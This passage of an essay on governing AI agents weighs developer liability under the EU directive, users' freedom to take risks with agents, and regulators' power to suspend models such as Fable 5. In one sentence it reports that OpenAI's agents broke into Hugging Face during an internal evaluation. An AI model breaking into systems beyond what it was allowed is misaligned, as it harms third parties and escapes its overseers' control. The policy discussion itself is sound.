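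Making developers pay for harm would reduce this conflict of interest. AI Futures Notes objects that liability could delay public release without affecting internal use, because internal use causes no direct harm. That premise is doubtful, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The EU directive might cover some internal use, because it counts a company that develops a product for itself as a manufacturer. But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not.

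Users know best what an agent is worth to them. Someone who cannot use a keyboard may gain far more from one than an official or an engineer would guess, and adults are generally free to take risks with their own property. This is a good reason to let people choose an agent that runs on a separate computer, has its own email account and can spend only a small amount. It does little to justify letting them connect the agent to an inbox that contains other people's private information, or assuming that a beginner understands what could go wrong.

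A regulator can act for people who are neither customers nor shareholders. It can also hold every company to the same standard, so that a careful developer does not lose customers to a careless one. The main objection is that officials know less about the product than developers do and may stop it for bad reasons. Officials are also more likely to be blamed for a disaster than for benefits people never received, which may make them too cautious. The suspension of Fable 5 kept customers from using it for almost three weeks, and the government has not published enough for anyone else to judge whether the suspension prevented any harm.

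Regulators could answer part of this objection by publishing their standard before a launch, giving reasons for each refusal and allowing the developer to appeal. They would sometimes have to omit the details of an attack from those reasons, because readers could use them to attack other models with the same weakness.
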